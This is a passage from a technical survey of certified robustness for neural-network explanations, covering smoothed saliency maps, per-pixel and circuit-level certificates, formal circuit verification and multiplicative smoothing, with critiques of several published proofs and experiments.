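Suppose $K = 10$ and the 7th score provably beats the 13th. If an attack left fewer than seven of the original top ten in place, at least four newcomers would have entered the top ten. Newcomers come from rank 11 or below, so one of the four must originally have ranked 14th or lower. The original top seven all stay at or above that newcomer, so they must also be in the new top ten, which contradicts the assumption that fewer than seven remained.

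The theorem compares the sampled map of the original picture with the exact averaged map of the altered one. Computing the second map from a finite sample adds another sampling error, which the certified overlap does not cover.

### Why ordinary SmoothGrad gets an empty guarantee

The theorem does not apply to SmoothGrad as Smilkov and colleagues defined it, because signed gradients have no fixed range. Levine and colleagues therefore tested the scaled version described earlier, which divides the absolute gradient at each noisy copy by its largest entry. With the usual 50 copies, the theorem can certify the order of two scores only if they differ by at least twice the margin, or 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, even if the attack is negligibly small.

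Increasing the number of copies to 8,192 lowers the required gap for a tiny attack to 0.062, but the guarantees were still close to zero. A scaled version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients did even worse, with a best certified overlap of 0.00023 of the top $K$, or about seven of the 30,000 highest-scoring values.

The rescaling is probably the cause, because a few extreme gradients set the scale for the whole picture. If the largest value at each noisy copy is 50 times that of a typical prominent pixel, the prominent pixel scores 0.02. According to the table, with 8,192 copies even a pixel that scores 0.10 cannot provably outrank one that scores zero.

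Levine and colleagues' results with an intermediate method support this explanation. The method sets all but the highest-scoring pixels to zero and scales the rest relative to the maximum, and it guaranteed almost nothing. When they also set the top 1% of pixels to 1 and scaled the other nonzero pixels relative to that cut-off, the guarantees became almost as good as those of their final method. Capping the highest scores therefore matters more than zeroing the low ones.

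### Sparsified SmoothGrad

The final method, Sparsified SmoothGrad, replaces the gradient sizes with zeros and ones. For each noisy copy, it gives a 1 to a fixed share $\tau$ of the pixels, those with the largest absolute gradients, and a 0 to the rest. It then averages these values across the copies, so a pixel's score is the share of noisy copies in which it ranked near the top. This score resembles the vote share in Cohen's theorem. A pixel that consistently ranks near the top scores close to 1 even if its gradient is always far below the maximum.

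Levine and colleagues computed certificates for a standard ResNet-50 on 64 ImageNet validation pictures. Each certificate gives the share of the top 20% of pixels guaranteed to stay in the top 20% after any change to the picture of Euclidean size 0.03. They plotted the certified share that 60% of the pictures reached or exceeded. Sparsification raised this share from almost nothing to a substantial part of the top pixels, and the sparsified maps looked about as clear as SmoothGrad's.

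However, a Euclidean change of 0.03 is very small for a picture of this size. Raising a single colour value by one step in an ordinary image file is a change of 0.004. The certificate covers one-step changes to at most 58 of the 150,528 values. Changing all of them by one step, the smallest attack that Ghorbani and colleagues plotted, gives a distance of 1.52, about 50 times the certified size.

To test larger changes, Levine and colleagues attacked the maps of 144 CIFAR-10 images. They used the version with the top 1% clipped, because a gradient-based attack cannot make progress on a map of only zeros and ones, and ran the attack on a separately trained, smoother copy of the network. They measured how much the top quarter of pixels overlapped before and after the attack. The clipped and sparsified map was significantly more stable than SmoothGrad. It was also more stable than its certificate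 guaranteed, which suggests that the certificate is loose for changes of this size.

In the same test, the version of SmoothGrad that squares its gradients was about as stable as the sparsified version when both used the same number of noisy copies. But the ImageNet certificate for this kind of map never exceeded 0.00023. The size of a certificate therefore depends heavily on whether the map suits the proof, and a map without a useful certificate may still resist known attacks.

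### Guarantees from privacy theory

Liu and colleagues generalise sparsification. They convert each noisy map into a ranking and give each rank a fixed weight. The weights fall smoothly from the top rank to the bottom, whereas in sparsification they drop from 1 to 0 at a cut-off. The final map is again an average over noisy copies.

Their proof replaces the floor function with Rényi divergence, the measure of distance between distributions that Li and colleagues had used for class labels. With Gaussian noise, moving the input by a Euclidean distance $\ell$ creates a divergence of order $\alpha$ equal to $\alpha \ell^2/(2\sigma^2)$ between the two clouds of noisy copies. Computing maps from the copies cannot increase this divergence, and the averaged maps inherit the limit. Liu and colleagues then calculate the smallest divergence $\epsilon_\alpha$ that would allow enough pixels to leave the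 top $K$ to bring the overlap below a chosen share. The overlap cannot fall below that share for any change smaller than

$$\sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{2\epsilon_\alpha}{\alpha}}$$

for whichever $\alpha$ gives the largest value.

They also claim a guarantee against attackers who can change every input value by up to $\ell$, using a flatter-topped distribution in place of Gaussian noise. They tested it on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with marked object positions, using the VGG-16 network and 50 noisy copies, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. For $\ell$ = 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, the certified overlap was 67.2%, 50.8% and 27.1%, and the overlap under actual attacks was 67.4%, 65.6% and 62.8%.

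These certificates would be remarkable, because moving all 150,528 values of a standard ImageNet picture by 0.03 is a Euclidean change of 11.6, nearly 400 times the change that Levine and colleagues covered. But the proof calculates the divergence for a single input value that moves by $\ell$. The noise on different values is independent, so in the version of the divergence used here the contributions add up, and an attack on $n$ values creates $n$ times as much divergence. The Euclidean guarantee still holds for Gaussian noise, because the sum then depends only on the Euclidean length of the change. It does not hold for the flatter noise, and the percentages for per-value attacks do not follow from the argument.

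The attack results are not strong evidence of stability either, because Liu and colleagues designed the attacks against the plain gradient map and then reused them on the smoothed one. Comparing their map with Sparsified SmoothGrad under the same attacks is more informative. Their map kept about 10% more of its top pixels, and the advantage grew with fewer noisy copies. With 15 copies, the overlap was 60.8% for their map and 47.7% for Sparsified SmoothGrad.

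### Ranks, distances and angles

Top-K overlap and distance can rank the similarity of attribution maps differently. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, show two altered versions of the same map. The version closer to the original in distance shares only 36% of the original's top 50 pixels, while the more distant one shares 92%. Distance counts small changes to thousands of unimportant pixels, which a viewer would never notice. A guarantee that limits distance can therefore allow the top pixels to change completely.

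Chen and colleagues propose to measure ranking thickness, the average lead of an important feature over an unimportant one along straight lines from the input to nearby points. If $h$ is the lead at the input itself, and $H_i$ and $H_j$ describe how fast the two scores change there, the thickness within a distance $\epsilon$ is at least

$$h - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\|H_i - H_j\|$$

The expression shows that widening the lead or reducing the curvature helps protect a ranking. Chen and colleagues train networks to do both. After an attack on the ranking on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network kept 66.5% of its top 50 pixels, and a network trained with the best variant of their method kept 78.0%.

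This method gives no certified radius for an individual picture, despite the word "provable" in the paper's title. Thickness is an average, so it can stay high even if one point in the neighbourhood reverses the ranking. The lower bound also uses only the rates of change at the original input, and it fails if the score function curves much more sharply a short distance away.

*A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (Wang and Kong, 2023) makes a similar assumption openly. It uses no noise and assumes that the map changes linearly near the picture. The largest change in the map is then $\xi\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of the attack and $\xi$ is the largest singular value of the map's derivative, which is the greatest factor by which the derivative stretches a small change to the picture. Requiring the attacker to preserve the label does not lower this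 bound, because reversing the worst change to the picture alters the map by the same amount, and in the linear approximation at least one of the two directions keeps the label.

The assumption holds most of the time. For attacks of Euclidean size 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the share of attacked maps that moved further than the bound varied with how the network was trained but never exceeded 0.42%. For attacks of size 0.05 on handwritten digits, it reached 6.2%. Wang and Kong then enlarged the bound for individual pictures by a factor measured in the worst direction, and the enlarged bound covered every attack they ran. It is therefore a good estimate of how far a map can move, but it does not rule out a larger movement under an untried attack.

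In their next paper they returned to smoothing. Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, draw the noise evenly from a ball of radius $r$ and bound the cosine similarity of two maps, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The balls around the original and the altered picture overlap, and only the parts outside the overlap can make the two averages differ. If no map is longer than $M$, the averaged map therefore moves by at most $A = M V_U/V_S$, where $V_S$ is the volume of one ball and $V_U$ is the volume that belongs to exactly one of the two. From this they derive a minimum cosine similarity of

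$$\frac{\|h\|}{\sqrt{\|h\|^2 + A^2}}$$

where $\|h\|$ is the length of the averaged map.

The last step is wrong because it assumes that the map turns furthest when the displacement is perpendicular to it. A displacement that also points partly backwards turns it further. The correct minimum similarity is $\sqrt{1 - A^2/\|h\|^2}$, which applies only if $A$ is smaller than $\|h\|$. Two balls that just touch provide a counterexample. If the map points one way throughout the first ball and the opposite way throughout the second, the similarity of the averages is −1, but the published formula gives a positive number. Wang and Kong's 2023 paper had already used the correct relation between distance and angle.

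The mistake matters most for large pictures, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. On ImageNet the published bounds run from 0.17 to 0.30 for attacks of size 0.5 to 2, and hardly depend on the noise radius. Even at the most favourable setting, a noise radius of 3.5 and an attack of 0.5, the two balls have practically no overlap. $A$ is then $2M$, which is enough to completely reverse any map, so the corrected argument guarantees nothing. Half of each ball would overlap only at a radius of about 144, which means noise with a standard deviation of 0.37 on every input value. The formula may still well describe how ordinary networks behave, since none of the 200,000 attacked digits in the paper's tests fell below the published bound.

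### An exact guarantee without noise

Some networks allow a very different certificate. In *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019), Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use the fact that a ReLU network consists of flat pieces. Each hidden unit is either on or off, and as long as no unit switches, the whole network is a linear function with a constant gradient. The Euclidean distance from an input to the nearest switch is

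$$\min_j \frac{|z_j|}{\|\nabla z_j\|}$$

where $z_j$ is the value entering hidden unit $j$, which switches at zero. Within that distance, the gradient map does not change at all.

This certificate applies to the original network's own gradient, with its signs and sizes intact, and involves no sampling error. But it requires full access to the network, and the distances it certifies are tiny. For a four-layer network trained on handwritten digits, the median was 0.0006, less than a sixth of one brightness step in a single pixel. Lee and colleagues then trained networks to have larger flat pieces, which raised the median to 0.0092 at the same accuracy of 98%, and to 0.0297 at 97%. In the 97% network, some flat pieces contained both 1s and 7s, so those digits received exactly the same gradient for each class score, even though people would give different reasons for telling them apart.

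Calculating the distance for 299-by-299-pixel images required too much computation, so Lee and colleagues instead searched for nearby points where the gradient differed most. Their training reduced the median difference by only about 6%. Smoothing scales better because it averages across many of the flat pieces without having to locate the boundaries between them. Its guarantee therefore applies to the averaged map, not to the network's gradient.

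### What a certified map leaves out

The generality of the first view is also its main limitation. The theorem of Levine and colleagues holds for any function with values between 0 and 1, even one unrelated to the network. For example, a map that marks the same central disc in every picture has a perfect certificate at every radius.

Even when the map comes from the network, sparsification removes much of the information in the gradient. Sparsified SmoothGrad starts from absolute values, so the map does not show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the class score. An attack that reversed the sign of every gradient value but kept its size would leave the map unchanged, with 100% overlap. The method also assigns a 1 to the same share of pixels in every noisy copy, however small their gradients, so a viewer cannot tell whether a few pixels dominate or the network responds weakly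 to all of them.

A defender of the first view can argue that viewers mostly look at which pixels stand out, and that displays usually discard the signs of the attributions and rescale their sizes anyway. This is a reasonable defence if the aim is to certify what people see, but the certified map then supports only claims about location. It doesn't show that a pixel counted in favour of the predicted class, or that it counted twice as much as another.

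Whole-map certificates also reduce the result to one number. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, 2025) object that this number does not show how stable each pixel is, that nobody can inspect it visually, and that a small group of unstable pixels can distort it. The last objection applies more to distances and angles, where a few large entries can dominate, than to top-K overlap, where each lost pixel counts once. The other two are harder to answer. Suppose 60% of the highlighted pixels in a picture of a dog are on its body and 40% are on its head. A guaranteed overlap of 60% would still hold if every highlighted pixel on the head disappeared.

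This loss of detail is avoidable, because the theorem behind the overlap compares individual pixels. Levine and colleagues use it to derive a guarantee for single pixels. If a pixel is among the top share $\tau$ in at least half of the noisy copies, its average score is at least 0.5, and only pixels that score above $\hat L(0.5)$ could overtake it after an attack. Exactly $\tau n$ pixels receive a 1 in each copy, so the average scores of all $n$ pixels add up to $\tau n$, and fewer than $\tau n/\hat L(0.5)$ pixels can score above $\hat L(0.5)$. With $\tau = 0.1$ and the settings of the worked example, $\hat L(0.5)$ is 0.285, so a pixel that is in the top 10% in at least half of the noisy copies provably stays in the top 35%.

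## Certifying an explanation part by part

Levine and colleagues' guarantee for a single pixel is imprecise because it concerns the pixel's rank in the averaged map, which depends on the scores of all the other pixels. An alternative is to take a majority vote across noisy copies on whether the pixel ranks in, say, the top 10%. Cohen's theorem applies directly to this yes-or-no vote. Repeating the vote for every pixel makes it possible to certify those with a clear result and abstain on the rest. This is currently the strongest form of the first view, because it shows which parts of the explanation the guarantee covers.

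### Segmentation with abstention

The technique comes from image segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a picture, for example as road, car or pedestrian. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, explain why two obvious ways of certifying such an output fail. Treating the whole labelling as a single label fails when many pixels change label under noise, because no complete labelling then wins a majority. A street scene from Cityscapes, a standard collection of traffic photographs, has about two million pixels that could change. The other way is to certify every pixel separately and report the smallest radius, which leaves the whole picture without a certificate if a single pixel has an evenly split vote.

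Fischer and colleagues leave such pixels out. They fix a threshold $\tau$ of at least one half in advance and give a pixel its winning label only if the label's vote share exceeds $\tau$. Otherwise they abstain. Every labelled pixel then has a share above $\tau$, so Cohen's formula gives all of them the same certified radius:

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

With $\tau = 0.75$, the radius is $0.67\sigma$. A higher threshold gives a larger radius and more abstentions.

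The theorem in the paper is slightly too strong. According to the theorem, the thresholded labelling stays the same for every change smaller than $R$, but the proof shows only that each certified label keeps its majority. Suppose a label has 80% of the votes and $\tau = 0.75$. In the worst case, a change of size $R$ lowers its share to 57%. The label still has a majority but no longer clears the threshold, so the method would abstain on that pixel rather than switch to another label. With this $\tau$, only a share above 91% is sure to clear the threshold everywhere within the radius.

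Certificates based on sampling can be false, and certifying every pixel creates many more chances of error than certifying a single label. If each pixel's certificate has a 0.1% chance of being false, a Cityscapes picture could contain about 2,000 false certificates on average. Fischer and colleagues therefore tighten the test for each pixel until the chance of even one false certificate in the whole picture is below 0.1%. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error by the number of pixels. Holm's correction starts with the pixels that have the strongest evidence and relaxes the requirement step by step, which leads to fewer abstentions at the same overall confidence.

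On 100 Cityscapes pictures processed at half resolution, with $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\tau = 0.75$, they certified the correct label for 88% of pixels within a radius of 0.17 and abstained on 6%. The same network without smoothing labelled 89% correctly. Most abstentions fell on pixels that the network had labelled wrongly or that the benchmark ignores, which is why abstaining lowered accuracy so little. Smoothing increased the time per picture from 0.4 seconds to 76.

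### A vote on every pixel

Anani and colleagues treat an attribution map as a segmentation with two labels. They compute the map for each noisy copy and, as in Sparsified SmoothGrad, label the top $K$% of pixels 1 and the rest 0. They certify a pixel as important if its share of 1s across the copies exceeds $\tau$, and as unimportant if its share of 0s does. Otherwise they abstain. Repeating this for several values of $K$ and overlaying the results produces a hierarchy. In one picture of a fish, the top 50% covers the whole animal and the top 5% marks its eye.

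In the main experiments, $\sigma$ is 0.15 and $\tau$ is 0.75, which gives a radius of 0.10. Anani and colleagues use 100 noisy copies of each picture and a confidence level of 99.9%. A pixel needs many more than 75 of the 100 votes, because the count must be high enough to rule out a true share of 75% or less. With Bonferroni's correction for the 50,176 pixels of a standard picture, it needs 96 votes.

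When they raised $\tau$ to 0.95, the certified share of the picture dropped to zero for every method. This was unavoidable with 100 copies, because a pixel whose true vote share is exactly 95% wins all 100 votes 0.6% of the time. That is more than the permitted error of 0.1%, so even a unanimous vote cannot prove a share above 95%.

This construction needs only the finished map, so it works with any attribution method. Anani and colleagues tested 12 methods on five ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-50-2, ResNet-152, VGG-11 and ViT-B/16. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches, and the others are convolutional networks. They chose 100 pictures at random from those that ResNet-18 and VGG-11 classified with high confidence.

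Five of the methods work backwards from the output: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, input times gradient, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Guided backpropagation keeps only positive gradients on the way back, and LRP divides the class score among the units of each layer in turn so that the total stays constant. Five others, CAM and its descendants such as Grad-CAM, combine the network's internal feature maps, weighting each by its importance to the class. The last two hide parts of the picture and record how the output changes. Occlusion slides a small mask across the picture, while RISE applies 6,000 random masks and averages them, giving more weight to those that leave the class score high.

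Anani and colleagues computed each explanation once for the input pixels and once for the network's final spatial layer, enlarging the coarse final-layer map to the size of the picture. They used three measures:

- The certified share is the percentage of pixels that they could certify as either important or unimportant.
- The localization score uses a two-by-two grid of pictures from different classes. It is the share of certified important pixels that fall in the picture of the class being explained, so chance is 25%.
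- The deletion test blanks out the certified important pixels, starting with the smallest $K$, and records how far the network's confidence falls.

| Method | Input layer | Final layer of the convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | Highest certified share, near-perfect localization at $K$ = 10% | High certified share, good localization |
| LRP | Second-highest certified share, near-perfect localization at $K$ = 10% | Good localization |
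| Occlusion | Low certified share, near-perfect localization at $K$ = 10% | High certified share, good localization |
| CAM and its descendants | Localization worse than chance | Good balance, best at small $K$ |
| Integrated gradients, input times gradient | Almost no certified pixels | Good localization |
| Plain gradient, guided backpropagation | Almost no certified pixels | Highest certified share, localization at chance |

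RISE and LRP come out best overall. At the input layer of ResNet-18, deleting their certified pixels also caused the steepest fall in confidence. RISE kept its good balance on the vision transformer, where most other methods did poorly. (Anani and colleagues did not run LRP or CAM on it.)

RISE is probably stable in part because it is coarse. Its masks start as grids of six by six cells, and averaging thousands of them gives neighbouring pixels almost the same score. Final-layer maps are also coarse. For the vision transformer, 196 values are stretched over 50,176 pixels. An explanation can therefore have a separate certificate for every pixel without having pixel-level detail. LRP's result is more impressive in this respect because its certified maps show the finest detail.

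The certified share is easy to misread when $K$ is small. At $K$ = 10%, a method that returned a freshly shuffled map for every noisy copy would leave each pixel out of the top 10% in about 90% of the copies. That is above the 75% threshold, so with enough copies the method would certify the entire picture as unimportant. At $K$ = 50% it would certify nothing, which makes that setting a fairer comparison. The localization score can also mislead, because it ignores how many pixels are certified. On Wide ResNet-50-2 and ResNet-152, the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients had the highest localization scores at the input layer but certified almost no pixels.

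### The best certificate goes to a constant pattern

At the final layer of the convolutional networks, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation had a larger certified share of the image than any other method. A larger radius reduced that share for most of the other methods but not for these two. Their localization was no better than chance, however, and Anani and colleagues found that both methods produced nearly constant grid-like patterns at that layer.

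They blame max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch. For the residual networks, average pooling is a more likely cause. These networks average each final feature map over all positions and then apply a linear layer, so the gradient of a class score with respect to those features is the same at every position and does not depend on the picture. Ranking such a map means breaking ties, and a fixed rule breaks them the same way every time. Every noisy copy then gives the same result, so every pixel is certified. In the grid test, a pattern that does not depend on the pictures spreads evenly over all four, so about a quarter of it falls in the correct one.

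The certificates are all valid, because the pattern stays unchanged as they guarantee. This repeats the central-disc example from the discussion of whole-map certificates, except that here the result arose unintentionally from two widely used methods.

The deletion test did not expose the problem either. Deleting the certified pixels of these two methods made the network's confidence fall steeply, which would normally count as evidence of faithfulness. Anani and colleagues suggest that the grid-shaped holes disrupt the network regardless of what they cover. Of the three measures, only localization showed that the maps were uninformative. That was possible only because the experimenters had built the pictures and knew where the evidence was, which they would not know for an ordinary photograph.

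Segmentation networks can fail in the same way. Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, certified a network that labels the parts of a face. When they raised σ from 0.5 to 1.0, its predictions collapsed, and the certified overlap with the true regions fell from an already poor 5% to 2%. Because collapsed predictions hardly vary, abstentions also fell, from 40% to 9% of pixels, which could be mistaken for a gain in stability.

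Niazi and colleagues argue that ordinary Gaussian noise mostly tests changes that never occur in real pictures. They shape the noise to follow the directions in which similar pictures differ, such as the width of a smile. At $\sigma = 0.5$, this raised the certified overlap from 5% to 57%. The two kinds of noise may differ in strength at the same $\sigma$, but they report that the choice of directions matters even when they match the strength. The certificate covers a region stretched along those directions, so it cannot replace a guarantee against an attacker who can change pixels freely.

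### From pixels to circuits

A circuit is a subset of a network's neurons, or of the connections between them, that researchers hold responsible for a particular behaviour. It shows which parts of the network handle the evidence that an attribution map locates in the input. To find a circuit for recognising crocodiles, researchers collect pictures of crocodiles, score every neuron by its contribution to the network's answer on them, and keep the highest-scoring neurons. But replacing a few of the pictures with equally good ones can produce a different circuit.

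*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) applies the voting scheme to this problem. Network components replace pixels, and the collection of examples replaces the picture. Gaussian noise can't usefully be added to a collection, so the method deletes each example independently with probability $p_{\text{del}}$ and runs the discovery algorithm on the rest. After 1,000 rounds, it certifies a component as in the circuit if the share of votes for it provably exceeds $\tau$, and as out if the share against it provably exceeds $\tau$. It abstains on the other components, which are also left out of the final circuit.

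The size of a change is now measured by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one collection into another. The noise consists only of deletions, but the guarantee covers all three kinds of edit. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) developed this result in *RS-Del* to protect malware detectors that read a program as a sequence of bytes.

Substitutions show how it works. Suppose someone replaces $r$ examples, and we apply the same random deletions to the old collection and the new one. With probability $p_{\text{del}}^r$, the deletions remove all $r$ replaced examples. The two collections are then identical, and so are their votes. At worst, the component loses its vote in every other round. If its original share was $\mu$, its new share is therefore at least

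$$\mu - (1 - p_{\text{del}}^r)$$

The component keeps its majority as long as this is above one half. Setting $\mu = \tau$ and solving for $r$ gives the certified radius, rounded down to a whole number of edits:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

For images, Anani and colleagues use $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$. One edit can change at most 40% of the votes, so a component that starts with 95% keeps at least 55%, which is still a majority. Two edits can change up to 64%, which could leave it with only 31%. The formula gives $\log 0.55/\log 0.6 = 1.17$, which rounds down to a certified radius of 1.

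The votes, the threshold, the abstentions and the correction for many simultaneous tests all carry over from Gaussian certification, but the geometry does not. Huang and colleagues found the Neyman–Pearson argument intractable for edit distance and used a looser bound. Under Gaussian noise, the radius grows without limit as the vote approaches unanimity, whereas under deletion it is limited by the deletion rate. At a rate of 0.6, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of 1. A larger radius requires deleting more of the data.

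The guarantee covers changes to the examples that a researcher chose for the analysis, but not changes that someone makes to an input while the network is in use. Replacing one picture counts as one edit, whether the new picture shows another crocodile or something unrelated.

*Certified Circuits* repeats the segmentation theorem's overstatement, with more serious consequences. Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit stays unchanged for every collection within the radius, but their proof shows only that each certified component keeps its majority. Suppose an algorithm selects a certain neuron unless one odd picture is present. Without that picture, the vote for the neuron is unanimous. If a researcher swaps the picture in and the deletion rate is 0.6, the picture survives in 40% of the rounds, so the neuron's share drops to 60%. The neuron keeps its majority but falls well below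 the required 95%, so it leaves the certified circuit after a single edit. At this deletion rate, no vote share is high enough to rule that out.

### How well certified circuits perform

Anani and colleagues tested each circuit by switching off everything outside it and measuring how often the network still gave the right answer. They tried a range of circuit sizes and reported the best result. The image circuits come from ResNet-101, with 100 ImageNet classes and 50 pictures per class. The language circuits come from GPT-2 Small. In its two "indirect object" tasks, the model completes a sentence about two people with the right name. In the "greater-than" task, it names the year that follows the one in the prompt.

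| Test | Accuracy: full network | Accuracy: ordinary circuit | Accuracy: certified circuit | Size: ordinary circuit | Size: certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| ImageNet-A (pictures that fool classifiers) | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
| OOD-CV (unusual poses and settings) | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% | 27% |
| ImageNet-C (blurred pictures) | 57% | 72% | 92% | 70% | 42% |
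| ImageNet-O (objects outside the ImageNet classes) | 81% | 93% | 98% | 70% | 42% |
| Indirect object | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 12.9% |
| Indirect object, hard version | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Greater-than | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4% | 1.0% |

Sizes are percentages of the network's candidate components. The certified circuits are smaller in every row and at least as accurate. The threshold is part of the reason, because the image circuits were clearly less accurate when Anani and colleagues used the same 1,000 rounds but kept every neuron with a simple majority. In the circuit for digital watches, the certified neurons responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the excluded neurons responded to hands and wrists.

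The accuracy figures for images are less impressive than they look, because each circuit is tested only on pictures of its own class. A crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. Such a bias would explain how part of the network can score 94% on pictures where the whole network scores 7%. The ImageNet-O results also suggest this bias. The pictures in that dataset show objects that belong to none of the 1,000 classes, so no answer the network can give is correct, and a score of 98% can only mean that the circuits keep returning the class they were built for. The ImageNet row also uses the same pictures to find the circuits and to test them. A fair test would include pictures of other classes and count false alarms.

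The gains also depend on the method and the architecture. The table reports results for neurons selected by a relevance score. When Anani and colleagues selected them by activation strength instead, certification raised the ImageNet accuracy only from 80% to 82%. On the vision transformer, certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two percentage points.

The language results are more convincing, because the right answer changes from prompt to prompt and the test prompts are new. The benefit here is mainly in circuit size, though on prompts with added distractions, certified circuits for the hard indirect-object task were right 91% of the time, versus 85% for ordinary circuits of almost the same size.

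Anani and colleagues report one of the largest radii for language, 59 edits, on the greater-than task, using 100 prompts and a deletion rate of 0.99. A round then keeps one prompt on average, and 37% of rounds keep none. The guarantee relies on the 55% of rounds in which none of the 59 altered prompts survives, and in two-thirds of those, no prompt survives at all. Most of the certified agreement therefore comes from running the algorithm with no prompts. Excluding the empty rounds would make the deletions dependent on one another, so the formula would not apply as it stands.

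The problem disappears with more data. With 1,000 pictures per class, the same deletion rate leaves about ten pictures per round, and the certified image circuits still beat the ordinary ones at a radius of 59. With 50 pictures, accuracy fell at large radii. Anani and colleagues list this need for data as a limitation, along with the lack of tests on larger language models. They also warn that readers might mistake a certified circuit for a complete account of the network's behaviour. Computing time is not much of an obstacle, because the algorithm can score each picture once and reuse the scores in every round. Finding a certified circuit for one class took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 for an ordinary one.

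### Verifying that a circuit matches the network

A discovery algorithm that always returned the same ten neurons would get a perfect certificate under this scheme, because the votes don't measure how closely the circuit matches the network. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) certify this match in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* by proving that a particular circuit's outputs stay within a tolerance $\delta$ of the full network's for every input in a continuous region, such as all small changes to a given set of pictures.

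For the proof, Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. They then give it to a verifier, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs over a region of inputs. If the bounds show that the two outputs never differ by more than $\delta$ in that region, the circuit passes. The proof uses no random noise. To find a small circuit, they start with the full network and remove components one at a time, keeping each removal only if the remaining circuit still passes.

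They compared this with the usual practice of checking only sampled inputs. On CIFAR-10, 46.5% of the circuits found by sampling matched the network throughout the region, and on handwritten digits only 19.2% did. The verified circuits all matched by construction and were only slightly larger, averaging 19.2 components on CIFAR-10 compared with 16.5 for those found by sampling.

A second guarantee concerns the components outside the circuit. To test a circuit, researchers must set these to some value, often zero or an average, and the choice can affect the result. Hadad and colleagues prove that the circuit's output stays close to the network's for every combination of values that these components take over a region of inputs. Among the CIFAR-10 circuits, 46.4% of those found with zeros and 33.3% of those found with averages met this standard.

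This kind of proof rules out the constant pattern, since a circuit that ignored the input could not match a network that responds to it. It does not address the instability that *Certified Circuits* targets, because a different batch of pictures may still lead to a different verified circuit. It is also slow. Finding one input-verified circuit on CIFAR-10 took about 50 minutes, compared with a quarter of a second by sampling, and current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models.

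## The view that the prediction, not the map, should be certified

The certificates described so far guarantee that an explanation is stable. They do not test whether the highlighted features are enough to produce the network's prediction, so even a constant grid pattern can be certified. The second view is that the prediction should be certified instead. It counts an explanation as trustworthy if the model makes the same prediction from the selected features alone, and still does when a few more are revealed.

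*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) gives an example of an explanation that fails this test. A vision transformer labels a photograph "goldfish" with 98.7% confidence. SHAP, an attribution method that scores each feature by its average contribution across many combinations of features, selects a quarter of the picture. With the rest hidden, the model still predicts "goldfish", at 95.9%. But when one more patch of 28 by 28 pixels is revealed, the prediction changes to "axolotl", at 55.1% to 30.2% for "goldfish".

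### Consistency and hard stability

Xue and colleagues reduce an explanation to a mask $\alpha$, with a 1 for each selected feature and a 0 for each of the others. The masked picture $x \odot \alpha$ keeps the selected features and sets the rest to zero. An explanation is consistent if the model gives $x \odot \alpha$ the same label as the full picture $x$. It is stable if adding any combination of the other features to $x \odot \alpha$ leaves its label unchanged.

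Full stability is impractical to guarantee. If an explanation selects 16 of 64 patches, there are $2^{48}$ ways to reveal more, or about 280 trillion. In *CIS 7000 Lecture 20 Part 2*, Xue tells students that they probably cannot guarantee full stability for real models. The practical target is hard stability, which Xue and colleagues call incremental stability. It requires the label to stay the same when any set of up to $r$ features is added. The certified radius is then a number of features instead of a Euclidean distance.

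Hard stability does not require the map to stay the same when the picture changes. If an attack like that of Ghorbani and colleagues moves the highlighted region from a dog's head to its body, both selections can be hard-stable, since either may be enough for the model to answer "dog". Hard stability also does not require consistency, which means that the model gives the selection the same label as the whole picture. A selection that shows only sky, which the model labels "kite", can be hard-stable even if the model labels the whole picture "goldfish". Consistency needs a separate check, which takes one extra run of the model. A selection must also be small to be informative, because selecting the whole picture passes both tests.

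### Smoothing by hiding features

Gaussian noise is poorly suited to this question. Revealing one 28-by-28 patch changes 2,352 colour values. If hidden pixels are black and visible ones have a typical value of 0.5, the change has a Euclidean size of about 24. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 90% of the votes, Cohen's theorem gives a certified radius of 0.64. With the same share of votes, a radius of 24 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 19, on pixel values that range from 0 to 1.

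Xue and colleagues show that adding the noise to the mask instead does not help. A mask value of 0 might become 0.3, which gives the classifier a faint version of a pixel that the explanation leaves out. The smoothed score then depends partly on excluded pixels, so a guarantee for it doesn't apply to the masked picture.

Their method, multiplicative smoothing (MuS), randomly masks the input by multiplying each feature by 1 with probability $\lambda$ and by 0 otherwise. The smoothed classifier averages the base classifier's class probabilities over many such masks. At $\lambda = 1$ it is identical to the base classifier, and smaller values hide more features.

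The masking need not be independent across features, which lets Xue and colleagues use a small number of masks. The features can be pictured at fixed positions around a circle. A window covering a share $\lambda$ of the circle moves round it in $q$ steps, and each step produces a mask that shows only the features inside the window. Most of the experiments use $q = 64$, so 64 runs of the base classifier give the exact average. The certificate therefore has no sampling error, unlike Gaussian certificates.

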